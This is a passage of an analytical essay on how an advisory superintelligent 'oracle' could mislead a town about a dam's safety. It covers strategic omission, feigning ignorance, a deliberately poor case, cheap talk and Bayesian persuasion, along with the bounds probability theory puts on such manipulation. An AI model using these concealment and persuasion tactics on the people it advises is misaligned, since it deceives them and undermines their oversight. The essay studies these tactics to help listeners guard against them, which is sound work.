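The town must know that the oracle has the data, as Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Otherwise, silence may just mean that the oracle doesn't know.

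The town must also know what the oracle wants. Suppose the town is sure that the oracle has the data, but thinks it equally likely to want a high or a low estimate. An oracle that wants a high estimate can then hide any share below half, and one that wants a low estimate can hide any share above half. Silence leaves the town's estimate at 50%, where it started.

A listener can learn from an oracle's silence only if the oracle can't fake its evidence. Grossman's examples are claims that an outsider can check after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond, and he says buyers would treat a seller who won't guarantee such a claim as having said nothing. A doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague to check, and so is an oracle's remark that a dam is "well designed", although an engineer can test a few of the dam's anchors.

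The argument requires that disclosure carry no burden. Grossman concedes that a doctor could hardly explain his contribution to ulcer research to a patient, who might need four years of medical school to follow it. A superintelligence would presumably know many things that are this hard to explain. Even a small burden would let the oracle hide some information. If disclosing the data were as bad for the oracle as a five-point drop in the town's estimate, it would stay silent about any share below 10%. The town would put a silent oracle's share at 5% on average, so revealing a share of exactly 10% would raise the estimate by five points, which would only offset the burden of disclosing it.

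Finally, the listener has to be sceptical enough to read silence as the worst possible news. Milgrom describes another stable outcome, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman never says anything useful. He rejects it because a buyer who receives a precise and relevant report has no good reason to ignore it. His buyer can also detect when the salesman is holding something back. He suggests studying a buyer who can't verify how much data exists, but leaves that case to others.

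### An adviser who may not know

The premise about knowledge often fails in business. Company managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the earnings. Dye (1985) tried to explain this reluctance in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, and Jung and Kwon (1988) developed his explanation in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the manager has bad news or no news. A manager with bad news can therefore pass for one with no news, so managers disclose only the better news.

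An oracle in this position is an information-limited adviser, meaning that it may lack evidence on the question, so its silence could be innocent. The anchor example shows how much such an oracle can hide. Let q be the probability that the oracle has the anchor data. If it has no data, it stays silent. If it has the data, it discloses the share when it is above some cutoff t and otherwise stays silent.

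The town then hears nothing in two kinds of case. With probability 1 − q the oracle is ignorant, and the share averages 1/2. With probability q × t the oracle is hiding a share below the cutoff, and these shares average t/2. The town's estimate after silence is the weighted average:

estimate after silence = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + q × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + q × t]

At the cutoff itself the oracle must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so the estimate after silence has to equal t. Substituting t for the estimate and rearranging gives q × t² + 2(1 − q) × t − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

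t = √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q))

| Probability that the oracle has the data (q) | Cutoff, and the town's estimate after silence (t) | Average of the shares it hides | Chance that a silent oracle is hiding data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 99% |

Unravelling still begins, but it soon stops. If q is 0.5 and the town at first takes silence to mean 50%, it will realise that the oracle would hide any figure below 50%, and lower its estimate to 41.7%. The next round lowers the estimate to 41.4%, and after that it barely changes. If the town were certain that the oracle had the data, the same steps would take the estimate from 50% to 25%, then 12.5%, and on towards zero.

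Because of the square root, even a small doubt about what the oracle knows lets it hide a lot. If the town's doubt is one in a hundred, the oracle can hide the worst 9% of possible shares, and the doubt would have to fall to one in ten thousand to shrink that to 1%. But the oracle gains less by hiding as q rises. If q is 0.99, the town will take silence to mean that only 9% of the anchors are sound, even if every anchor has failed, and that should be enough to make it drain the reservoir.

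This concealment hurts advisers with nothing to hide. When q is 0.5 and the oracle really has no data, the town's estimate is 41%, although the true share in such cases averages 50%. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same trade-off with a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces high quality and keeps quiet about low quality, so buyers slightly overrate a bad product because its seller might just have had an inconclusive test.

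An oracle's reputation for knowing a great deal makes the facts it selects less persuasive. It also makes listeners more suspicious when the oracle leaves something out, so an oracle that seems limited can omit more than one that seems to know everything.

### When a superintelligent oracle could pass as ignorant

The cutoff depends on what the town believes about the oracle's knowledge, and that belief may be wrong. Suppose the town puts q at 0.5 but the oracle in fact always has the data. The oracle will hide every share below 41%. Those shares average 21%, but the town will estimate 41% each time. More careful reasoning wouldn't help, because the town has reasoned correctly from a false belief about its adviser.

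How easily an oracle could feign ignorance depends on the question. Nobody would believe that a superintelligence didn't know whether a seven-digit number is prime, or what a published accident report concluded. It could much more plausibly claim not to know whether a dead man hid a second will in his attic, or whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year. The condition of the anchors is somewhere in between. Even if the anchors have no sensors, a superintelligence might be able to work out their condition from thirty years of seepage records. The town has no good way to tell whether it can, and might reasonably assume that the oracle knows no more about the anchors than the town's engineers do. People are probably most likely to underestimate an oracle on questions like this, where the answer depends on inferences that no human could make.

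Some safety measures make the excuse of ignorance more believable. An oracle in a sealed room without an internet connection has an obvious reason not to know things. If the designers later give it a live feed from the dam, the same silence should worry the town more, because q has gone up. A log of everything the oracle has read would help show whether it had seen the anchor data, but not what it had worked out from other sources.

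If the oracle never states falsehoods, the town can largely restore the missing premise with a follow-up question of the kind used in truthfulness amplification. It can ask whether the oracle knows, and an oracle that knows can't answer "no". But an oracle that is 85% confident that most of the anchors have failed might truthfully say that it doesn't know, meaning that it isn't certain. The town should instead ask for the oracle's best estimate, since an oracle that can answer questions at all can hardly claim to have none.

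### When there isn't room for everything

An oracle may have a good excuse for leaving things out even when everyone knows it has the data, because any usable answer has to be selective. Some designers favour very short answers for safety, and these would give the oracle that excuse on almost every question.

Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a fixed number of observations. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst thing reported. Suppose an oracle is advising a town about a dam with ten sections, each with a condition score that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the oracle has room to report three. It reports the highest scores, 95, 85 and 75. The town should conclude that the other seven sections score below 75, with an expected average of 37.5, which makes the expected average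 for the whole dam about 52. If the oracle had room for all ten and still reported only three, a sceptical town would score each missing section at zero. The town cannot draw that conclusion when the oracle has room for only three, and the true average could be anything from about 26 to 78.

One remedy is to limit the oracle's choice of what to include. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, study an adviser who can disclose some but not all of what he knows, and show that in certain circumstances, rules that limit his discretion make his disclosures more informative. The earlier pool of ten facts, each of which favours a true claim 60% of the time and a false one 40%, suggests why. If the oracle may show only one fact but can pick any of the ten, it will find a favourable one almost always when the claim is true and 99.4% of the time when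 it is false, so a listener who began at 50% should barely change their estimate. If the listener chooses the fact in advance, a favourable result raises the probability to 60% and an unfavourable one lowers it to 40%.

The listener can also decide what will count as persuasive. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) consider a request whose merit depends on two things, when the listener can check at most one. They look for the rule that makes the listener most likely to accept justified requests and reject unjustified ones, given that the speaker will say whatever is most likely to succeed. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006), they examine which statements should convince a listener when the true situation limits what the speaker can say.

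A similar example shows how much a good rule can achieve. Five inspectors have examined a dam, three looking at the wall and two at the foundations. Each was equally likely to pass or fail it, independently of the others. The town wants to keep the reservoir full only if at least three passed it, but the oracle can quote only two. If any two passes will persuade the town, the oracle can succeed whenever at least two inspectors passed the dam. The town then decides wrongly when exactly two passed it, which happens in 10 of the 32 possible combinations, or 31%.

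Now suppose the town announces that both quotations must come from inspectors of the same part. If three or more inspectors passed the dam, at least two of them examined the same part, so the oracle can always make a justified case. The rule fails only when exactly two inspectors passed the dam and both examined the same part, which happens in 4 of the 32 combinations, or 12.5%. If the oracle quotes one wall inspector and one foundation inspector, the town can infer that it had no matching pair, so at most two inspectors passed the dam. The town has therefore learned something about the three reports the oracle left out. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the best rule in their setting never requires the listener to decide at random, and that following it is still the listener's best choice after the speaker has spoken.

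### How people read silence in the laboratory

All of this assumes that listeners draw the correct conclusion from what they don't hear. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do. In its laboratory game, a sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. The theory predicts that senders will disclose voluntarily.

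The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much a sender withheld was strongly related to how that sender expected receivers to act. Those expectations were accurate on average, so the senders probably weren't withholding by mistake. The receivers mostly acted on their stated beliefs, but many weren't sceptical enough about silence when they had no repeated feedback.

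In the anchor example, an oracle that always has the data could exploit this quite easily. If the town takes silence at face value, it believes the share is 50%, while the hidden shares average 25%. If it reasons one step further, it believes 25%, but the oracle then hides only shares below 25%, which average 12.5%. Each step halves the error, but wherever the town stops, its estimate is still twice the average hidden share.

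The condition about feedback matters for advice from an oracle because people who take advice often never find out what the adviser left out. Someone who is repeatedly shown what each silence hid may learn to distrust it. A simple game is also easier to reason about than an open conversation, in which the listener may not notice that anything is missing. The experiment used human senders, though, and people might be more or less suspicious of a machine's silence. The senders' accuracy in predicting their listeners is perhaps the more worrying finding, since a superintelligence would presumably predict them better.

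### A deliberately poor case

If silence counts against an adviser, a weak case should too. An oracle that could have chosen from a hundred facts but offers only three weak ones probably had nothing better. One objection is that an oracle that secretly wants the reservoir drained could pretend to want it full, then argue for the dam's safety so badly that the town concludes the dam is dangerous.

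This trick could work only on a town that has misjudged what the oracle wants. If the town correctly believes that the oracle wants the reservoir full, a poor case makes the oracle less likely to get its way. The trick also weakens the more the town expects it. Suppose an oracle that really wanted the reservoir full would make a poor case 90% of the time if the dam were unsafe and 10% of the time if it were safe, while an oracle that was only pretending to want this would always make one. A town that starts at 50% and doesn't suspect the oracle of pretending should raise its probability that the dam is unsafe to 90%. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the oracle is pretending, it should go only to 77%, and if it thinks there is a 50% chance, only to 63%. If it is certain that the oracle is pretending, it learns nothing from the poor case and should stay at 50%.

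A salesman's silence is easier to interpret than a superintelligence's, because a salesman's motives are usually clear, while a superintelligence's own designers might misunderstand its aims. Here too the town is safer relying on results it can check. If engineers test all the anchors and find them sound, that finding doesn't depend on which decision the oracle wanted.

An adviser may also understate its case without any trickery. *Selected Facts* analyses a sender who always wants a proposal accepted and a receiver who wants to accept only if the average value of its aspects is high enough. In the sender's best outcome, the sender doesn't always reveal the strongest fact available, so the receiver has to allow for a better case than the one presented. The rule about the five inspectors can have the same effect. If the two most favourable reports came from one wall inspector and one foundation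 inspector, the oracle would leave one of them out and quote a less favourable pair from the same part of the dam.

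## How far a perfect reasoner can be misled

Many receivers in the disclosure experiment were not suspicious enough of silence, and an oracle could exploit mistakes like that. A listener would be harder to mislead if she applied Bayes' rule correctly to everything she observed and knew how the oracle decided what to say. She could still end up believing something false, but probability theory limits how often this can happen, and those limits don't depend on how clever the oracle is.

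### Why she can't expect to be persuaded

The engineer in the dam example began with a 20% chance that the dam was unsafe, and learning of the crack took her to 60%. Since 60% of unsafe dams and 10% of safe ones have such a crack, she had a 20% chance of finding one before she looked (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1). If she had looked and found no crack, her estimate would have fallen to 10%. Weighting each result by its chance gives

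0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%

which is where she started. A Bayesian listener's possible later beliefs always average out to her present belief. This rule often goes by the name of conservation of expected evidence. If she expected the evidence to leave her at 30% on average, she would already have a good reason to believe 30%.

She may still be fairly sure which way an answer will push her, but a likely small rise has to be balanced by a small chance of a large fall. If she is 95% sure that the oracle's next answer will raise her belief from 20% to 21%, the other 5% of cases have to lower it to 1%. This applies to lies, omissions and refusals as much as to plain facts, as long as she treats whatever the oracle does as something she has observed.

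### Two limits

The averaging rule limits how often an oracle can bring her to any particular level of belief. Call her prior p, and let c be the belief at which she would act. The cases in which she ends at c or higher contribute at least c times their probability to the average. The other cases can't contribute less than zero. Since the average has to equal p,

chance of reaching belief c ≤ p ÷ c

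When she is at c or above, she gives the claim at most a 1 − c chance of being false, so

chance of reaching belief c while the claim is false ≤ p × (1 − c) ÷ c

The oracle can raise a perfect reasoner's confidence in a claim from 1% to 90% at most 1.1% of the time, and at most 0.11% of the time when the claim is false.

| Prior | Belief needed | Highest chance of reaching it | Highest chance of reaching it while the claim is false |
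|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 20% | 19% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 30% | 90% | 33% | 3.3% |

The limits protect people well against firm false beliefs, but much less against actions they take on a mild suspicion. The first row is therefore the most worrying. People leave a building if they think there is a 5% chance of a bomb in it, and someone who starts at 1% could be made to leave for no reason almost one time in five.

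They also apply to one claim at a time. If an oracle discusses a thousand claims that she thinks are 1% likely, it could raise her confidence to 90% on about eleven of them, of which about one would be false. If any one mistake would serve the oracle's purpose, its chance of success is higher than the figure of 0.11% suggests.

A longer conversation doesn't help the oracle get past either limit. It could keep talking and stop when she reaches 90% confidence, but her final confidence, averaged over the conversations that reach 90% and those that never do, must still equal the confidence she started with.

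### The prosecutor and the judge

An adviser can sometimes reach both limits exactly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full result.

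If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he investigates perfectly, she convicts only the 30% who are guilty. Out of 100 defendants, his best test returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge correctly works out that a "guilty" result leaves a 50% chance of guilt, and she convicts because the model has her decide ties in the prosecutor's favour. She therefore convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

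The judge's beliefs are accurate on average. She is 50% sure that each person she convicts is guilty, and half of them are. She is certain that the 40 people she acquits are innocent, and they all are. But she gains nothing from the investigation, because it replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions.

The prosecutor gains because he cares about verdicts, which don't have to average out the way beliefs do. Lowering the judge's belief from 30% to zero in some cases doesn't hurt him, since she would have acquitted anyway, and it lets him raise her belief to 50% in others. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an adviser can generally benefit when the listener wouldn't do what he wants by default, there is some possible news he would like to share, and a small change in her belief wouldn't change her decision.

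A listener who acts in proportion to its beliefs is harder to exploit. Suppose a town lowers its reservoir in proportion to its probability that the dam is unsafe. An oracle that cares only about the average water level then can't gain anything, because its answers can't change the town's belief on average. Many decisions don't allow a proportional response. A court, for example, must either convict a defendant or acquit.

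### What the prosecutor's promise is worth

The 60% depends on commitment: the adviser binds itself in advance to a reporting rule that the listener knows. If the prosecutor could secretly repeat the test until it came back "guilty", that result would no longer imply a 50% chance of guilt. Kamenica and Gentzkow think the assumption is reasonable when a law requires disclosure, a school fixes its grading scale, or researchers must register a drug trial before they enrol anyone. A company could perhaps approximate this commitment by freezing an oracle's software, but the listener would also need to know what reporting rule the frozen software follows.

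Suppose instead that the prosecutor knows who is guilty and has made no promise. If he can prove guilt, and the judge knows that he can, she will take his silence as a sign of innocence and convict only the 30 guilty defendants. If he can only say "guilty" or "innocent" without proof, he will say "guilty" every time, so she will ignore him and convict nobody. The judge therefore convicts 60, 30 or no defendants, depending on what she can rely on.

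Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication can help the adviser more than commitment does. An oracle in the prosecutor's place couldn't get this judge to convict more than 60% of the time by lying, selecting facts or talking at great length, as long as she understood what it was doing.

In laboratory experiments that Frechette (2017) presented, people seemed to grasp the basic logic. Senders worked out how to exploit commitment, and receivers worked out how to respond. Commitment made communication less informative when the information was verifiable and more informative when it wasn't, as it does in the prosecutor's case. But senders conveyed more verifiable information than the theory predicts, and less unverifiable information.

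A well-meaning adviser may also have reason to use a reporting rule like the prosecutor's. In *Exploration and Persuasion*, Slivkins (2021) considers an adviser who wants people to try an option that looks worse but might be better. Each person prefers what looks best now, so without help people might never try the other option.

Suppose treatment A has the same score for everyone, either 4 or 8 out of 10 with equal probability, so patients expect 6. They expect 5 from treatment B. The first patient takes A, and the oracle learns its score. If it publishes the score, the next patient tries B only when A is a 4, which is half the time. If it gives only a recommendation, it can recommend B whenever A is a 4 and also one time in three when A is an 8. A patient who hears "take B" then expects A to score 5, so B is an equally good choice. Patients try B two thirds of the time, and later patients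 benefit from what the oracle learns. This works only if the oracle withholds the score, so a listener can't conclude from an oracle's reticence alone that its aims are bad.

### Talk that nobody can check

Much of what an oracle said might be cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker gives up nothing to make and the listener can't check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, find that when the adviser's interests differ somewhat from the listener's, the adviser in effect reports only which part of the range of possible values the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that equilibria of this kind exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

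In the example of the dam's steel anchors, the town starts with the same beliefs as before. The oracle knows the share of sound anchors, but it now aims to bring the town's estimate as close as possible to ten points above the true share. It can't usefully report exact figures. If the town believed them, the oracle would add ten to each. The town would learn to subtract ten, the oracle would then add twenty, and soon the town could learn nothing from the figures.

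The town can still believe a vaguer report. Suppose the oracle says "low" when the share is below 30% and "high" when it is above. The town then estimates 15% or 65%, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the true share is exactly 30%, the oracle prefers an estimate of 40%, which is equally far from both. If the share is lower, saying "low" brings the town's estimate closer to the one the oracle prefers, and if it is higher, saying "high" does. The oracle therefore has a reason to be vague, but no reason to lie about which range the share is in.

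With a bias of ten points, at most two messages can work. A bias of five points allows three, a bias of one point allows seven, and a bias of 25 points or more allows none. If the oracle's goal is the highest possible estimate regardless of the truth, it will always send whichever message produces that estimate, so the town learns nothing from it.

### Persuading people who know what the adviser wants

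An adviser with a fixed and openly known aim can sometimes persuade a listener by cheap talk, but not if the listener has only two actions to choose from, as the judge does. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2017) gives the example of a think tank advising a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. Exactly one of the reforms is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker gains 1 from a good reform and loses 3 from a bad one, so he will pass a reform only if he is at least 75% sure it is good. The think tank gains 2 if he passes reform 2, 1 if he passes reform 1, and nothing if he passes neither. The lawmaker knows all this.

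If the think tank stays silent, he does nothing. Suppose instead that it always recommends reform 2 when reform 2 is the good one, but when reform 1 is the good one, it recommends reform 1 two thirds of the time and reform 2 one third of the time. A recommendation of reform 1 is then certain to be right, so he follows it. A recommendation of reform 2 is 75% likely to be right, which leaves him indifferent, and he follows it half the time.

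The think tank can now expect a score of 1 from either recommendation, since a 50% chance of 2 averages out to 1. It therefore has no reason to depart from the pattern, and it does better than the zero it would get by staying silent. The lawmaker also gains, by a third of a point on average. His willingness to turn down the think tank's favourite keeps the advice honest enough to use. If the think tank could commit to the same pattern of recommendations, he could safely follow every recommendation, and its average score would rise to 5/3.

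People can also believe an adviser's comparisons when they would not believe its praise. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* that an adviser with a known, fixed aim can always say something credible if it has information about at least two things.

Suppose an oracle wants the town to buy it an upgrade and doesn't care whether it gets new sensors or faster computers. The town thinks the value of each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, independently of the other, and will pay only for an upgrade whose expected value is at least 60. Each has an expected value of 50, so the town buys neither. The town would learn nothing if the oracle said both were excellent. But if the oracle says the sensors are worth more than the computers, the town can believe it, because the oracle would get an upgrade whichever it named. The better of the two is worth about 67 on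 average, so the town buys the sensors. On average this is a good purchase, but the oracle gets its upgrade even when both are nearly worthless.

This works even if the adviser cares more about one thing than the other. Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe a news network that wants to exaggerate two scandals, one of them much more than the other. Each possible combination of how serious the scandals are is a point in a square, and a straight line through the middle divides the square in two. The network reports which side of the line the truth is on. If it prefers to report one side, turning the line through half a circle swaps the sides and reverses that preference. Somewhere in between, the network must be indifferent between the two reports, so it has no reason to lie. At that position, playing up the scandal it cares more about raises the audience's estimate of that scandal only slightly,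 while playing up the other scandal raises the estimate of that one a lot.

In these examples the listener gains from the advice on average, but a group of listeners may not. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's voting model, each voter decides better with the information, but they can all end up worse off because they also react to one another's decisions. The town also has to know what the oracle wants. If the oracle secretly preferred computers, its comparison of the two would be much less useful.

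### A book that converts every reader

The dialogue *On self-deception* seems to describe a much more powerful kind of persuasion. Its convert to Zoroastrianism asked a superintelligent AI for a library with a book for each major religion and one for atheism, each written to convince him personally even though he would know its purpose. He then threw dice to choose one.

No such library could reliably convert a perfect reasoner who knew what it could do. If he gives Zoroastrianism a 1% chance of being true, then by his own estimate a book can leave him 90% sure of it at most 1.1% of the time. Suppose the library has twenty books, each arguing for a different position, and that no two of the positions can both be true. His priors for them add up to at most 100%, so his chances of being converted by each book add up to at most 111%. If he picks a book at random, the chance that it leaves him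 90% sure of its claim is at most 5.6%.

A commenter on the dialogue takes the second possibility seriously. He argues that a reader who expects fairly good arguments and finds extraordinary ones will convert, because he has underestimated the AI. The commenter adds that the reader can't make this happen on purpose, since he would know that his low opinion of the AI was false.

Another commenter objects that knowing a book contains strong evidence is different from having read the evidence. Learning that a playing card is black makes it more likely to be the ace of spades, but no more likely to be an ace. Seeing the ace of spades proves that it's an ace. Perhaps reading the book's arguments could settle the question in the same way. One difference, which also comes up in the discussion, is that seeing the ace of spades rules out every other card, while reading the Zoroastrian book gives the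 reader no reason to think the other nineteen are less convincing.

Real readers might also stop reasoning properly when a text is designed to make them do so, but a perfect reasoner would not.

### Whether people can bias their own inquiries

The convert was trying to deceive himself, and philosophers have asked whether anyone could do this by choosing what evidence to look at. Derek Parfit suggested that people who want to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid those by atheists. Salow argues in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that this can't work for someone who reasons well and is aware of what they are doing.

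He calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if, before it starts, the person can expect it to increase the support for that claim on average. Suppose a man wants to believe that his colleagues like him. If he asks a friend to tell him if they do and to say nothing if they don't, he will learn from the friend's silence that they don't. If he hints that he would like a compliment, his knowledge of the hint cancels the bias, because a compliment becomes weaker evidence that they like him and the lack of one becomes stronger evidence that they don't.

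Salow treats one-sided books the same way. A reader who picks up a creationist book expects it to contain some facts that are awkward for evolutionary theory, and should already have allowed for them. The book counts against the theory only if those facts are more awkward than expected. If they are less awkward, reading it should make the reader more confident of evolution. Similarly, jurors who have heard only the prosecution have no reason yet to think the defendant guilty if its case is about as strong as they would expect from one-sided advocacy.

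Deciding when to stop looking doesn't get around this. Salow considers someone who knows that a coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and wants to find out which. He could decide to keep tossing until heads are ahead of tails, which is certain to happen eventually. But being ahead isn't always evidence of bias. If a biased coin would land heads two thirds of the time, stopping after a single head favours bias by only 4 to 3, while stopping after 50 heads and 49 tails favours fairness by about 240 to 1. He will often get weak support for bias and rarely get strong support for fairness, and the two balance. An oracle that keeps presenting results until they look good faces the same problem, if the listener can see how many it went through.

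Salow excludes some methods that do work. Printing the case for a claim in a clean font and the case against it in Comic Sans may well change what someone believes, but it does so by exploiting a known weakness in their reasoning. A man could also ask a friend to tell him in a year that he is popular, then forget that he had asked, but this works only because he has lost some of his evidence. A long conversation with an oracle might easily mislead someone in the same way if they couldn't remember how it started.

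Salow's formal proof also assumes that people can always tell what evidence they have, which some philosophers deny. They hold that seeing a red wall gives conclusive evidence that it is red, while seeing a white wall under red light gives no such evidence, even though the two look identical. Salow replies that the man could then ask his friend to paint a wall red if the man is popular and to shine a red light on a white wall if he isn't. Looking at the wall could give the man evidence that he is popular but never evidence that he isn't, which is absurd.

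An oracle could take the place of the wall. Suppose an honest oracle and a deceptive one would give a listener the same reassuring answer. On Salow's view, she has the same evidence in both cases, namely that the oracle gave that answer, and she has to allow for the chance that a deceptive oracle would have given it too. She might instead think that the answer proves she is safe if the oracle is honest and gives her no evidence if it isn't, but then asking could only ever reassure her.

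### When the listener is wrong about the oracle

The limits are calculated from the listener's own probabilities, and the oracle may have better information. If it already knows that the dam is unsafe, it can expect the engineer's inspection to raise her estimate from 20% to 40% on average (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10%), even though she can't expect any rise on average. This expected rise is not in itself a sign of manipulation. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies persuasion between people who start from different beliefs.

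A perfect reasoner is more easily misled if she is wrong about how the oracle behaves. Suppose she gives a claim a 1% chance of being true, and thinks the oracle would always assert it if it were true and would assert it only one time in a thousand if it were false. When the oracle asserts it, she correctly calculates from these assumptions that the claim is 91% likely to be true. Beforehand, she put the chance of hearing a false assertion at only 0.1%. But if the oracle would have asserted the claim regardless, it can raise her confidence to 91% every time, and if her 1% estimate was accurate, the claim will be false 99 times out of 100.

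Her beliefs about the oracle can protect her even if they aren't exactly right. Suppose she considers several ways in which it might behave, and gives the way it actually behaves a probability of w. She then gives every outcome at least w times its true probability. The true chance of misleading her is therefore at most her own limit divided by w, again provided that her prior for the claim was fair. For a claim that starts at 1% and has to reach 90%, her own limit is 0.11%. If she gave the oracle's actual behaviour a 10% chance, it can mislead her at most 1.1% of the time. If she gave it a 1% chance, that rises to 11%. If she gave it one chance in a thousand, the limit is above 100% and gives her no protection.

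In a review of the theory, Kamenica (2019) says that it concerns decision makers who understand how the information reaching them is generated. A judge may understand this about a forensic test, but it is much harder to understand about a superintelligence, which might choose its answers in ways that nobody has thought of. A listener can hardly assign those ways a sensible probability.

The claim itself may also be new to her. Salow's proof assumes that nobody discovers new possibilities during an inquiry. In a LessWrong discussion also called *Bayesian persuasion*, one contributor expects that defining the set of possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. If an oracle describes a way for dams to fail that no engineer has imagined, the town has no prior for it, and so no p to put into the formula.

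## Listeners who cannot do the calculation

The limits on misleading a perfect reasoner assume that she can finish any calculation Bayes' rule requires. Neither people nor computers can. To allow for selection, a listener has to work out what the adviser would have said in every situation she thinks possible, which can be much harder than judging the facts themselves.

### A speaker who lists theorems

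In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski argues that no listener whose beliefs a computer could calculate can always make a complete correction. The speaker in his argument is simple and straightforward, and the listener could easily predict what it will say next at every step.

The listener is assumed to meet three conditions. First, she has a rich set of hypotheses: for any list of statements a computer program could print one by one, she gives a nonzero probability to the speaker working through that list. Second, she believes the speaker is honest, so she becomes certain of any statement the speaker makes. The speaker may omit things but can't say anything false. Third, her beliefs are minimally consistent: her probabilities for a statement and its negation never add up to more than 100%. This last condition is weak, since she needn't notice when one statement follows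 from another.

One such program prints the theorems of arithmetic, the statements that follow from a standard set of axioms. It goes through all possible proofs in order of length and prints the conclusion of each valid one. Suppose the speaker is reading out this list, and the listener at first thinks the probability of this is one in a million. If each line is twice as probable on this hypothesis as on the others, twenty lines will make her more than 50% sure of it, and a few more will take her past 90%.

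Every theorem appears somewhere on the list. She is 90% sure that the speaker will eventually state any given theorem, and she is certain of whatever the speaker states. She must therefore already be at least 90% sure of every theorem, including those whose shortest proofs would fill a library. By the third assumption, she can give at most 10% to any statement that the axioms disprove. Anyone who could calculate her beliefs could then sort provable statements from disprovable ones by checking whether her probability is above 50%.

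No program can do this sorting. If one could, somebody could write a second program that runs the first on the statement "the second program will print 0", then prints 1 if the answer is "provable" and 0 if the answer is "disprovable". The axioms can establish what a program prints when it stops, so the first program gets this statement wrong either way. A computer therefore can't calculate the beliefs of a listener who meets all three assumptions.

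A commenter objected that the problem comes from expecting the listener to know in advance everything the speaker will ever say, and has little to do with honesty or selection. Nobody, the commenter argued, can model a speaker that well, honest or not. Demski replied that his listener can have a perfect model of the speaker among her hypotheses, and that each assumption is harmless by itself. He added that Bayesian theory doesn't allow for consequences she hasn't worked out yet. If a hypothesis implies something, she has to give it the matching probability now. Another participant said that a listener could believe that the speaker is honest or that it will go through this particular list, but not both.

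The two sides disagreed more about what to blame than about whether the argument works. Demski conceded that the argument would contain few surprises for people who already study how to reason about unproved mathematics, and that its natural target is an orthodox Bayesian. The commenter agreed.

The practical harm to an oracle's listeners seems limited. The result rules out a perfect general method of allowing for selection, but nobody needs a correct opinion about every theorem, and the proof gives an oracle no way to exploit the lack of such a method. Still, people are often in the situation the result describes. A town may know that its oracle mentions only the inspections that favour a full reservoir, and never work out what this implies about the dam.

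### Finding the right facts

The adviser has calculations to do as well. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) considers an adviser who has a collection of facts and wants to raise a listener's belief in some claim to a certain level, such as 90%. The adviser may show any of the facts and withhold the rest, and must work out whether any selection would be enough.

This can be difficult because one fact can change what another means. Suppose a damp patch has appeared below the dam, and the town considers five causes equally likely. Three are harmless (rain, a burst water main and a natural spring) and two are dangerous (a leak through the wall and a leak under the foundations). The town is therefore 60% sure that the patch is harmless.

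The oracle knows two relevant facts, both of which rule out rain and the water main. One also rules out the wall, leaving the spring and the foundations, and the other also rules out the foundations, leaving the spring and the wall. Either fact alone lowers the town's confidence to 50%, so an oracle that wanted to reassure the town and judged its facts one at a time would hide both. But together they leave only the spring, and the town becomes certain that the patch is harmless.

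With a hundred facts, there are about a million trillion trillion possible selections. A computer that tried a trillion every second would need around 40 billion years to try them all. Wojtowicz classifies the problem as NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Finding a mathematical proof of limited length is hard in the same way.

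The published proof has a gap because it treats sets with no element common to all of them as if no two of them overlapped. The result still holds, probably because the adviser's task contains a well-known hard problem called set cover, which is to find the smallest group of sets that together include every item on a list. In the damp patch example, the adviser wants facts that together rule out every unwelcome explanation but as few welcome ones as possible.

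In this account, the adviser does the hard work of selecting the facts, and the listener can quickly confirm that a good selection supports the claim. Wojtowicz thinks this helps explain why information that was already public can still persuade people, since they had the facts but hadn't worked out how to arrange them. It may also explain why law, advertising and politics have employed so many skilled people.

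However, checking is easy only for a listener who takes the facts at face value, as Wojtowicz's listener does. If she wants to allow for how the adviser selected the facts, she has to ask which ones the adviser would have shown if the claim were false. To answer that, she may need to solve the adviser's hard problem herself, once for each situation she thinks possible. Rebutting the adviser by finding a selection of the same facts that supports the opposite conclusion is equally hard.

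### What more computing power would buy

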